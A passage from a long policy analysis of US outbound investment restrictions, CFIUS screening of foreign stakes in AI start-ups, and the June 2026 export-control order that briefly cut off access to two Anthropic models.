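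A company that uses every model unmodified can still claim that it is not a developer, provided the final rule keeps something like Note 2. Manus could not make that claim about its whole business, because it fine-tuned some of the models in a product it sold. Under Part 850, its investors could still reply that the fine-tuning took too little computing power to matter. Part 851 has no computing-power test, so one small fine-tuned model would be enough to make a company a developer.

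Benchmark's liability would also depend on what it knew. The COINS Act authorises the Treasury to stop Americans from "knowingly" engaging in prohibited transactions, so an investor who made a proper inquiry and found no sign of fine-tuning might have a defence. In practice, a fund about to lead a $75 million round in an agent company would be expected to ask whether the company had altered any of its models.

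On these facts, Benchmark could argue that Part 850 did not even require it to send a notice, but Part 851 would probably have required it to refuse the deal. If it invested anyway, the Treasury could force it to sell its shares and impose civil penalties up to the maximum under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Manus may also provide a new case, because in July 2026 Tencent was in talks to become its largest shareholder, according to The Business Times' *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026). Tencent and Manus's original investors planned to buy the company back from Meta for at least $2 billion. If Tencent ended up with 30 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the chief executive, Manus would count as Chinese under the control test even if its founders had no shares left. An American fund that joined the buy-back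 would also be making a new investment, with its own duties under whichever rule was in force when it invested.

### Ways around an investment ban

Until other countries adopt similar restrictions, a start-up that American funds have to turn away could seek money from investors in most of the world. The ban would bind American investors, the foreign funds they control, and Americans with a say in other funds' decisions. A Gulf sovereign fund with no American decision-makers could still invest in the Singapore company. Rhodium Group expects Washington to press its trading partners to adopt similar restrictions, using the economic-security clauses of its trade deals.

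Some start-ups hardly need investors. A forty-person company that rents a model by API buys no chips and pays for no large training runs, so subscriptions may cover its costs. An investment rule would not stop it from buying API access, because Part 850 does not restrict ordinary commercial contracts and the proposal mainly changes which companies Americans may partly own. A company like Cursor, which trained models on a huge scale, is more likely to need investors, because few businesses can pay for that much computing power out of early revenue.

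Public markets are another route for American investment, because the COINS Act excepts publicly traded securities and some passive stakes in investment funds, as Pillsbury explains. Americans could therefore buy shares in a Chinese AI company once it had listed in Hong Kong, although they could not have invested in it when it had forty employees. The exception makes more sense if the concern is investors' influence rather than the company's size, because a buyer of listed shares normally brings no contacts, advice or seat on the board. Most of the money also goes to another shareholder rather than to the company.

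A founder can also lose Chinese nationality by settling abroad and becoming a citizen of another country, because China does not recognise dual nationality. If both of the Singapore company's founders became Singaporean, and the company had no other Chinese owners, managers or operations, the nationality tests would no longer apply. The founders would still have the same skills, friends and former colleagues in China, but Part 851 does not seem to cover those. However, changing citizenship takes years, and a start-up may run out of money within months.

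### The argument over a flat ban

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the proposal by saying it aimed to prevent adversaries from using American investment to develop technologies that threaten US national security. Congress had cited related concerns in the COINS Act, including foreign military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. All of these concerns can apply to a start-up that is not dangerous when the investor first buys in. One argument for a wide ban is that a company's products and customers can change faster than its shareholders do.

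Rhodium Group attributes the end of the computing-power thresholds to the speed of the technology, which changes too fast for any single benchmark to identify advanced models for long. The evidence on scaffolds also counts against such thresholds, because a rule based only on training misses the improvement a good scaffold can bring.

But this is an argument against only one of Part 850's two tests. It is not a reason to drop the other, the end-use test, which never depended on computing power. A narrower rule could ban investment in systems for armies, intelligence agencies and mass surveillance, and require notice of investments in other AI systems. The Treasury could answer that intended uses are easy to hide and that a security ministry could use a document-sorting agent with few changes. That is plausible for agents with general abilities, but much less so for a program that recommends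 recipes.

Such a broad ban would also leave the US Treasury with less information about AI investments. The Treasury received about 100 notices in the first 21 months of the current programme, or about five a month, for chips and AI together. That is a small number, but officials learned about a deal that was going ahead from each one. If every covered AI investment became illegal, law-abiding investors would have none to report. The Treasury would have to rely on its own monitoring and on complaints from competitors, much as it did with Manus.

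The Treasury issued its first penalty under the programme, a $200,000 fine for Amidi, LLC, in July 2026 and announced it on 7 October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation* (2026). Ryan Majerus, a former US trade official, told Wiseman and Tang that he expected the changes to put "more teeth" into the programme.

The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, asked the Treasury for "clear, predictable, and operationally feasible rules" in a letter about the current programme's first six months, according to *ICI Urges Treasury to Refine Outbound Investment Rules*. A flat ban may be easier for funds to follow in one respect, because they would not have to estimate how many operations went into a model whose developer keeps the figure secret. But it may be harder in another, because they would have to decide whether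 a Chinese citizen can direct a company "or otherwise", which they could not settle by calculation. Jason Chipman of WilmerHale told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal would require more substantial compliance programmes. A large venture firm can afford one, but a smaller fund may avoid founders with Chinese passports altogether, including those whose companies the rule would allow it to support.

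Another objection is that foreign money would replace American money, and the start-up would still grow, only with different shareholders. Rhodium Group describes this worry mainly in biotechnology, where American drug companies could lose access to Chinese discoveries while European ones kept it. Downstream AI companies may find it even easier to replace an investor, since they need less capital. The plan to buy back Manus for at least $2 billion suggests that a successful one can find plenty of money in Asia. The plan is weaker evidence about a young company with no product, to which an early American investor might matter more.

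The reply is that American investors bring more than money. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that capital can speed up the development of military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. If the contacts and management help that American investors bring are hard to get elsewhere, a ban slows a start-up even when someone else provides the cash. But Part 850 still lets Americans give the same help for free.

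On 24 October, China's Commerce Ministry called on the United States to drop the proposal, warned of damage to economic ties and hinted at countermeasures, according to The News International's *China calls on US to drop proposed expansion of outbound investment restrictions* (2026). Yet China has also been restricting some of the same deals. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April 2026 and that its new outbound investment rules took effect on 1 July. One might conclude that the American ban is unnecessary.

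China, however, wants to keep companies and technology from leaving, while the United States wants to keep its money and expertise from going in. The Chinese government may welcome an American fund's minority stake in a start-up that stays in Beijing, and in that case only American law would prevent the investment. But Part 850 makes an exception for an American who buys out all of a company's Chinese owners, if the company then no longer counts as Chinese. If Part 851 keeps that exception, an American company could still try to buy a start-up like Manus outright and move its engineers to California, which is the kind of deal that China has started to block.

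## Screening foreign investment in American AI start-ups

If a start-up like Manus moved to California, it would become an American business, and different rules would apply to foreign investment in it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews such investments for national security risks. The Treasury chairs the committee, and its other members include the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.

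CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American company, whatever the company makes. Its power to review smaller stakes depends partly on the export control list, which leaves out most of what downstream start-ups make.

### From filing to decision

CFIUS says in its annual report to Congress for 2025 that the buyer and the American company usually decide whether to file. They can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a longer notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and CFIUS can add an investigation of another 45, plus 15 more in extraordinary circumstances.

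After assessing a declaration, CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, begin a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that the declaration doesn't give it enough information to decide. If CFIUS finds a risk, it normally looks for conditions that would remove the risk. It may limit who sees certain technology or data, require the company to keep some operations in the United States, or insist on a government-approved security officer. If no conditions are adequate and the parties do not abandon the deal, CFIUS can refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The president can block the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell.

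Parties file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor," meaning CFIUS will not reopen the deal unless, for instance, they gave it false information or broke a condition. CFIUS has no time limit for calling in a deal it has not cleared, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out. A fund that buys into an obscure start-up without filing could face a review years later, when the start-up matters more.

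### Control and smaller stakes

The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control broadly, as the power to decide important matters, such as which contracts to sign or whom to appoint as senior managers. An investor can have this power without a majority of the shares. In the regulation's examples, a foreign fund gains control by buying 7 per cent of a company along with the right to terminate its significant contracts. A 9 per cent stake with a veto over the dismissal of senior executives also gives control, but a 13 per cent stake with one of seven board seats and only standard protections for minority shareholders does not.

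Since February 2020 CFIUS has also had power over some investments that fall short of control. The 2020 rule, Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), extends to stakes in businesses that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations call these "TID U.S. businesses", for technology, infrastructure and data. The stake must also give the investor one of the following, according to the definitions in CustomsMobile's *Title 31*:

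- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, a right to observe its meetings, or a right to nominate a director
- a part in decisions about the company's critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data, other than by voting shares.

CFIUS exempts certain investors with close ties to friendly countries from this second kind of jurisdiction, but not from reviews of control.

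### How the gap in export controls carries over

The regulations define critical technologies mainly by reference to export controls. The definition covers arms, nuclear technology, dangerous biological agents, export-controlled "emerging and foundational" technologies, and items on the Commerce Department's control list for reasons such as national security or regional stability. A company that makes only unlisted (EAR99) software therefore does not count as a critical-technology business.

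Most agent software is probably EAR99. But some encryption software is on the list for national-security reasons, so a start-up that develops its own could qualify even though its AI is uncontrolled.

Using a critical technology is also different from making one. In one of the regulation's examples, a manufacturer buys a component that is a critical technology, checks only that it fits, and builds it into an uncontrolled product, but does not become a TID business. By analogy, a start-up that calls a lab's model by API would not become one even if the model were a critical technology. This matters now that the government has put export controls on two models. A start-up that fine-tuned such a model would have a weaker case, because it might be helping to develop the technology.

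Export classification also affects whether the parties must file. According to the eCFR, a declaration is mandatory for some deals with critical-technology businesses if the investor would need a US licence or similar permission to receive the technology. Most licence exceptions do not remove this duty. The parties must apply the same test to anyone who holds at least 25 per cent of the investor's votes. If the start-up has no controlled technology, this duty does not arise, whoever the investor is.

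The other mandatory filing applies when an investor acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the investor.

CFIUS defends relying on export controls as the "most reliable and accurate means" of identifying critical technologies. This approach has a practical advantage, since a company can look up its product's classification before it talks to investors. But BIS draws up its list to control exports, and a foreign director can learn much valuable information from a company whose product is not on the list.

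### When personal data brings a company in

A start-up with no controlled technology can still be a TID business because of the data it holds. The main threshold is identifiable data on more than one million people, including some US citizens, at any point in the previous 12 months. A company that held records on 1.1 million people in March and 900,000 in June still meets the threshold, unless it can show that by the time the deal closes it will no longer be able to hold or collect data on more than one million people.

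The data must also fall into a listed category, such as health conditions, location, fingerprints and face templates, insurance applications, or financial data that could reveal hardship. The numbers add up across categories, so financial data on 400,000 people and health data on 700,000 people are enough together. The data still count if the start-up pays another company to store them.

The one-million threshold does not apply to identifiable genetic test results, or to a business that tailors its products to US security agencies or their staff. Public records and most data on a company's own employees do not count.

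Many agent companies with millions of users may hold little data that qualifies. The list does not include names, email addresses or suppliers' price lists. It covers private messages only if they pass between users of a product that has such communication as a primary purpose. A conversation between a user and an AI agent does not obviously meet that condition, however revealing it is. A company whose agent reads medical letters or tracks a phone's location is much more likely to be covered.

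### Two purchases of 8 per cent

Suppose an American company sells an agent that helps patients book appointments and dispute medical bills. The agent runs on another company's model and contains no controlled technology, but the company that sells it keeps identifiable health data on two million people, most of them Americans. A private foreign fund that is not an exempt investor buys 8 per cent of the company's shares and gets one of its seven board seats.

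The fund does not control the company, because its position is weaker than the 13 per cent investor's in the regulation's example. But the company's health data makes it a TID business, and the board seat makes the purchase a covered investment, even if the new director never sees a patient's record. CFIUS can therefore review it. The parties do not have to file, because no critical technology is involved and the stake is far below 25 per cent. They would be wise to consider a declaration anyway, particularly if the fund is Chinese. CFIUS might clear the purchase on condition that the fund and its director have no access to patients' data.

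If the same fund bought the same stake in a company whose agent compares packaging suppliers for American retailers, CFIUS would have no jurisdiction. The company has no listed data, controlled technology or critical infrastructure, so it is not a TID business, and the stake does not give the fund control. The new director could read the source code, the instructions to the model and the plans for the next product. Export law would probably not prevent that either, because EAR99 technology needs no licence for most people and purposes.

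The result of screening depends heavily on the terms of the deal. For example, a foreign investor's power to cancel the start-up's contract with its model supplier could amount to control, since the product would not run without that contract.

| What the foreign investor gets | Company with the health data | Company without listed data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent and no special rights or access | CFIUS has no jurisdiction | CFIUS has no jurisdiction |
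| 8 per cent and one of seven board seats | CFIUS may review; filing is voluntary | CFIUS has no jurisdiction |
| 8 per cent and a veto over dismissing senior executives | CFIUS may review | CFIUS may review |
| 30 per cent and a board seat, for a company that a foreign state owns | Filing is mandatory | CFIUS may review if the stake gives control |
| The whole company, for a private buyer | CFIUS may review; filing is voluntary | CFIUS may review; filing is voluntary |

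A start-up can count as holding sensitive data because of the data it plans to collect. In one of the regulation's examples, a mapping start-up has far fewer than a million users but tells potential investors it will pass a million within two years, and is already preparing for that growth. It counts because it has these plans and location data is an integral part of its product. If the packaging company were about to launch a medical version and had made similar promises to investors, its deal could be covered too.

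CFIUS can also act if the investor's rights change later. If the packaging company let the fund choose its chief executive two years after the purchase, that would be a new covered transaction, even if the fund bought no more shares. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* lets a foreigner who invests through an American-run fund sit on the fund's advisory committee, on certain conditions, without making a covered investment.

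### AI software in the 2025 figures

The CFIUS report for 2025 has no category for AI and does not name the companies in the cases. The closest categories, software publishers and computer systems design, account for 40 of the 200 notices that did not concern real estate. This count includes deals that the parties withdrew and refiled, and many of the companies may have had little to do with AI.

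A company can fall under CFIUS's jurisdiction even if it has no controlled technology. CFIUS handled 207 notices and 140 declarations, 51 of them mandatory. Of these 347 cases, 166 involved companies with critical technologies and 14 involved real estate. In the other 167, CFIUS had some other reason for jurisdiction, such as foreign control or personal data.

Outright blocks were rare. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements, and parties abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they rejected its terms. The president issued orders on two deals. No public order from 2025 or 2026 appears to concern a downstream AI start-up, but this is weak evidence of how CFIUS treats such companies. The president must announce a decision, but CFIUS must by law keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions, so an AI company could have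 accepted strict conditions without the public knowing.

Small deals may also escape notice. In 2025, CFIUS identified thousands of potential transactions that nobody had filed. It investigated 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine. Its sources include news reports, commercial databases and public tips. If a foreign company quietly bought a ten-person agent developer, the deal might not appear in any of them, although CFIUS would have the power to review it.

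### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump issued the America First Investment Policy in February 2025. It called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier treatment for investors from allied countries who "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). An investor's connections may therefore matter more than before. A Japanese fund with a large Chinese backer, for example, could find it harder to invest in an American start-up than one without.

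A Known Investor Program would let CFIUS review some foreign investors' deals faster by having the investors answer detailed questions about themselves before they have a deal to file. The Treasury has tested this since May 2025 with some of the most frequent filers and asked for public comments in February 2026. According to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, the proposed criteria would require a history of filings, a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries. These criteria suit a sovereign fund that makes several American deals a year better than a small venture fund making its first.

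The fast track does not narrow the gap in jurisdiction. CFIUS states that neither the programme nor the pilot changes which transactions it can review. The fund that bought into the packaging company had no reason to file, so a quicker procedure would not affect it.

Bringing such deals under review would require a different change. If BIS put some agent software on its control list for national-security reasons, the software's developers would become TID businesses without any amendment to the CFIUS regulations. But they would also need licences for some exports, and perhaps to show their code to foreign engineers. Congress could instead let CFIUS review minority stakes in AI companies directly, which would not restrict their exports but would add legal costs to many harmless funding rounds.

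### Start-ups with no American business

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in a "U.S. business", which means an entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States. Having American customers is not enough. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign company with no branch, subsidiary, assets or staff in the United States is not a US business, even though it licenses technology to an American firm and gives remote support to customers in the country. The Singapore company could likewise have thousands of subscribers in Chicago without being a US business, as long as all its engineers work abroad.

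If half of a Singapore start-up's engineers work for a subsidiary in California, that subsidiary is a US business. If Tencent bought the Singapore parent, it would also gain control of the subsidiary, and CFIUS could review that part of the deal. CFIUS could seek to separate the California office from the new owner, but it would have no similar authority over the engineers and code in Singapore.

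The investor must also be foreign. Benchmark and Meta are both American, so Benchmark's investment in Manus was a matter for the outbound rules, and Meta's purchase raised no CFIUS question. Tencent's plan to buy into Manus could raise one if Manus still has an American branch or subsidiary.

As under the outbound rules, buying API access is not an investment, so CFIUS has no power over an American lab's sales to the Singapore company.

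## Export controls on the models themselves

CFIUS cannot stop an American lab from selling API access to a foreign start-up, but export law might. The US government has twice tried to use that law to control AI models. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that added the weights of the most powerful models to its control list, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told one lab that it needed a licence to let foreigners use two of its models, and by the end of that day no customer could use either model.

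### The control on model weights

Besides capping chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule created a category on the control list, 4E091, for model weights. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A lab would generally have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in close partner countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* mentions military uses, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and human rights abuses among the government's concerns. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the exemption for published weights for leaving most open-source development outside the controls.

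Few start-ups could have come near the threshold. Even Cursor's Composer 2.5 took less than half that much computing power, by the earlier estimate. The rule would not have affected a lab's API sales to the Singapore company either, because the weights would have stayed on the lab's servers.

The control on weights was still in the regulations in June 2026, but the government did not rely on it. The government wanted to stop foreigners from using a model, and a control on copies of the weights would not have done that.

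### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the frontier lab Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and only selected partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government considered this bypass much more serious than Anthropic did.

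This was an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a named item or customer. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, often before it published a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic did not name a customer or country. According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), the government had never used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

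Lutnick cited two legal grounds:

- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

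The licence requirement covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States, as HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes. Anthropic's foreign employees counted as foreign persons.

Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while still testing them.

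On 26 June Lutnick partly restored access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide it to organisations named in an annex to his new letter, or to foreign employees of those organisations or of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

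He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists the commitments he recorded in return: Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce may reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised government evaluators early access to some future models and a significant amount of computing power for their tests.

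| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General users | Selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Approved US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | General users worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks on admitting more partners |

### What happened to companies that used the models

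Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have depended on it completely. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout. Even so, one downstream company sued the government.

Legion LegalTech, based in San Jose, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and runs it on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the US government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government of exceeding its statutory powers.

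Legion's main worry was that it would permanently lose ground to competitors. This is hard to assess because competitors that used Fable 5 lost it too, while those that relied on other labs were unaffected. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no court ruled on its arguments.

Many companies may not have known whether the order affected them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised customers to search their software for anything that could call the two models, including aliases, fallback settings and services that automatically adopt the latest model. If the Singapore company had set its packaging agent to use Anthropic's newest model, the agent could have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June and stopped working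 on 12 June. Switching back to an older model would restore the service, but the company might first have to repeat its tests and check what it had promised its customers.

Ordinary software contracts are poorly suited to this kind of interruption. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, notes that customers typically get credits for short outages and may be able to terminate after long ones. This interruption lasted eighteen days, which is between the two. The firm suggests adding clauses on government orders that provide for reduced fees and help moving to another model. It also suggests requiring suppliers to tell customers about any order they receive, although this would have given Anthropic's customers at most 90 minutes' warning.

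### Whether an API call is an export

BIS's long-held view that remote use of software is not an export rests on three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. All three were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm also points to the Remote Access Security Act. Congress would have had little need for a bill giving BIS power over remote access if BIS already had it. This suggests that BIS lacks that power but does not prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt.

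Much depends on what the government controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But API customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the lab's foreign employees, including some who could fix a security problem.

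Model outputs are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information necessary for, among other things, the development or use of an item they cover. A model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool could therefore count as technology, but a comparison of packaging suppliers almost certainly could not. Lutnick's letter did not clearly rely on this theory. He put the licence requirement on the models, and Mayer Brown notes that he identified no controlled item that the models were necessary to develop or use.

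Controlling access to a model is the broadest option and has the weakest legal support. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access counts as the "release" that a deemed export requires. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one because it reveals nothing. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code.

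The government's best reply may be that access could amount to a slow release, because a customer who sends enough questions can train another model on the answers and reproduce some of the original model's abilities. This technique is called distillation. The Harvard essay counters that the deemed-export rule does not cover ordinary finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from one to something like its source code.

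The distillation argument is also too narrow to justify the controls the government would need. It might justify limits on customers who send millions of systematic questions, but a start-up that uses a model to compare packaging suppliers extracts very little of it.

Other statutes would not clearly solve the problem. The Treasury has used its sanctions powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the act that grants those powers protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. Restricting API access also faces a constitutional objection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) looks for lawful ways to constrain dangerous AI, but concludes that such a restriction would be a prior restraint, meaning that the government would stop speech before it happens. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints.

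Rozenshtein's analysis is more favorable to the government than the Harvard essay. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face and thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified as a precaution if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. But the critics have the better argument on the narrower question of whether an ordinary API call is an export.

BIS avoided that question in its November 2026 rule on data centres, which regulates the chips and not the service. But no court has ruled against the June theory, so the government could use it again.

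### What the order meant for foreign staff

The usual exemption for US citizens and green-card holders applied, but Lutnick's definition of a foreign person also included any company from outside the United States. If Anthropic had been able to separate foreign persons from its other users, the licence requirement would have applied to start-ups as follows.

| Who wants to use Fable 5 | Licence needed from 12 June? |
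|---|---|
| A Californian start-up's American engineer in California | No |
| Its Chinese co-founder in California, with a green card | No |
| Its Chinese co-founder in California, on a temporary visa | Yes |
| Its Canadian developer in Toronto | Yes |
| The Singapore company, whoever owns it or works there | Yes |

A release to a Canadian usually needs a licence only if an export to Canada would. But Lutnick required a licence for every destination, so a Canadian developer needed the same permission as a Chinese or Russian one.

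The restriction is less clear when an American engineer uses the model and passes the results to a foreign colleague. Greenberg Traurig warns that it might extend to indirect use, including through internal tools and agents that send requests to a controlled model. The letter put the licence requirement on Anthropic, not on its customers. But US export law also punishes people who help others break it, so a start-up that sent its Canadian developers' requests through an American's account would have risked punishment.

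If such an order came again, suppliers might try to separate users by nationality instead of shutting down. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy so it can collect data on citizenship and nationality. Separating users would help the Californian start-up's American staff keep working, but it would not help the Singapore company, which is itself a foreign person.

### Notice and review

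The departments of State, Defense and Energy can normally review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter does not need their formal agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed at a congressional hearing in July that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through such a review, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks.

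Section 4817 provides for an interagency process in which departments jointly identify emerging technologies before BIS controls them. If the two models never went through that process, Anthropic might have had a good argument against the order. It negotiated instead, and HSF Kramer thinks companies in Anthropic's position may get faster results by negotiating than by going to court.

A court challenge would be difficult. Congress exempted actions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of the ordinary law on rulemaking and judicial review, so a company usually has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but Lutnick set no public standard for granting one. His letter withdrawing the controls also defines no criteria for restoring them and provides no right to a hearing or an appeal, as Spencer Fane observes.

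Anthropic's commercial customers had even less protection, because the government dealt only with the lab and gave its customers no notice or chance to comment. At the hearing, the Democrat Gregory Meeks complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily bring more national security.

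### One order for every customer

Anthropic sold Fable 5 directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. When Anthropic switched the model off, requests failed for every company that used it, whether the company sold legal software or a travel planner. BIS did not need to know that these companies existed.

With an order on the supplier, the government therefore only has to deal with a handful of frontier labs and does not have to track downstream developers. But the order affects harmless agents as much as dangerous ones, and American start-ups as much as foreign ones if the lab cannot separate its users.

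To stop a single start-up, BIS would have to name it. If officials learned that the Singapore company was selling its agent to a Chinese intelligence agency, they could tell Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide any Claude model to that company. This would be much closer to how BIS has normally used is-informed letters, and the section on military intelligence would fit the facts far better than it fitted a worldwide ban.

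The start-up could then move to another lab. BIS could write to each American lab, or put the company on the Entity List so that every supplier would have to comply. Either measure would stop API sales only if API access counts as an export or if the labs chose not to dispute that it does. Anthropic complied quickly in June, so most labs would probably cut off a forty-person customer rather than go to court.

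An order could also name a use, such as finding vulnerabilities in other people's software. The supplier would then have to work out what each customer was doing, and a start-up might lose access because its legitimate security product looked suspicious.

### Why published weights fall outside the rules

The Harvard essay links the § 734.7 exception for published software and information to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. When a developer publishes a model's weights without restricting further distribution, BIS generally cannot require a licence for the copies that others make.

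The essay suggests that Anthropic might have claimed the same exception because so many people had used Fable 5. That argument seems weak, because the public could send questions to Anthropic's servers but could not download the model or share copies of it.

Export controls on models also have a practical limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. If the Singapore company ran Kimi on a rented server, a letter to an American lab would not interrupt its service. Moonshot could not switch off the company's copy even if the Chinese government told it to.

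The government would have to act before publication, which would be easier with an American developer than a Chinese one. Mark and Scher consider restrictions on open release a prior restraint as well. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some officials have nevertheless suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models, like other developers, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

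As long as published weights stay outside the rules, each order against a closed American model gives its customers a reason to switch to an open-weight one. The open-weight model may be less capable, but a start-up can keep using it whatever the US government decides. HSF Kramer expects businesses outside the United States to reconsider how far they can rely on American AI. If many of them adopted Chinese models, the US government would lose some of the influence over downstream companies that the June order gave it.

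### Voluntary testing and de facto licensing

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. Under it, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release, so officials can check for cybersecurity and other national-security risks. The order required agencies to create a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". It expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. Just Security argued in a separate article that the president could not have required licences this way anyway, because the order cites no statute that would allow it.

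The administration finalised the framework in August but, according to CBS News (2026), had still not published it on 10 September. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether a developer in the programme may still share its models with foreign governments.

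This criticism comes from more than one political side. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, had reached much the same conclusion by late June in its post *What Should Be Done* (2026), which cites the removal of Fable 5 and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

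OpenAI had shown the government its new model in advance and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. It called this a short-term step. No public record suggests that OpenAI received an is-informed letter. But Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's process.

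His remark supports the critics' description. A licensing system needs someone with the power to refuse permission. The executive order doesn't give officials that power, but the June letter showed where they might get it. The description still goes too far if it implies that every new model needs approval, since the framework is meant for the most capable models and officials have publicly intervened in only a few releases.

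Under a staged release, some downstream companies get a model weeks before others. In June, officials favoured organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A small start-up with foreign founders is unlikely to be among the early partners, and it cannot read the framework to learn how to become one.

A published rule would treat companies more evenly. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes publishing a computing or capability threshold while keeping the detailed tests classified, so that developers would at least know whether their model was covered.

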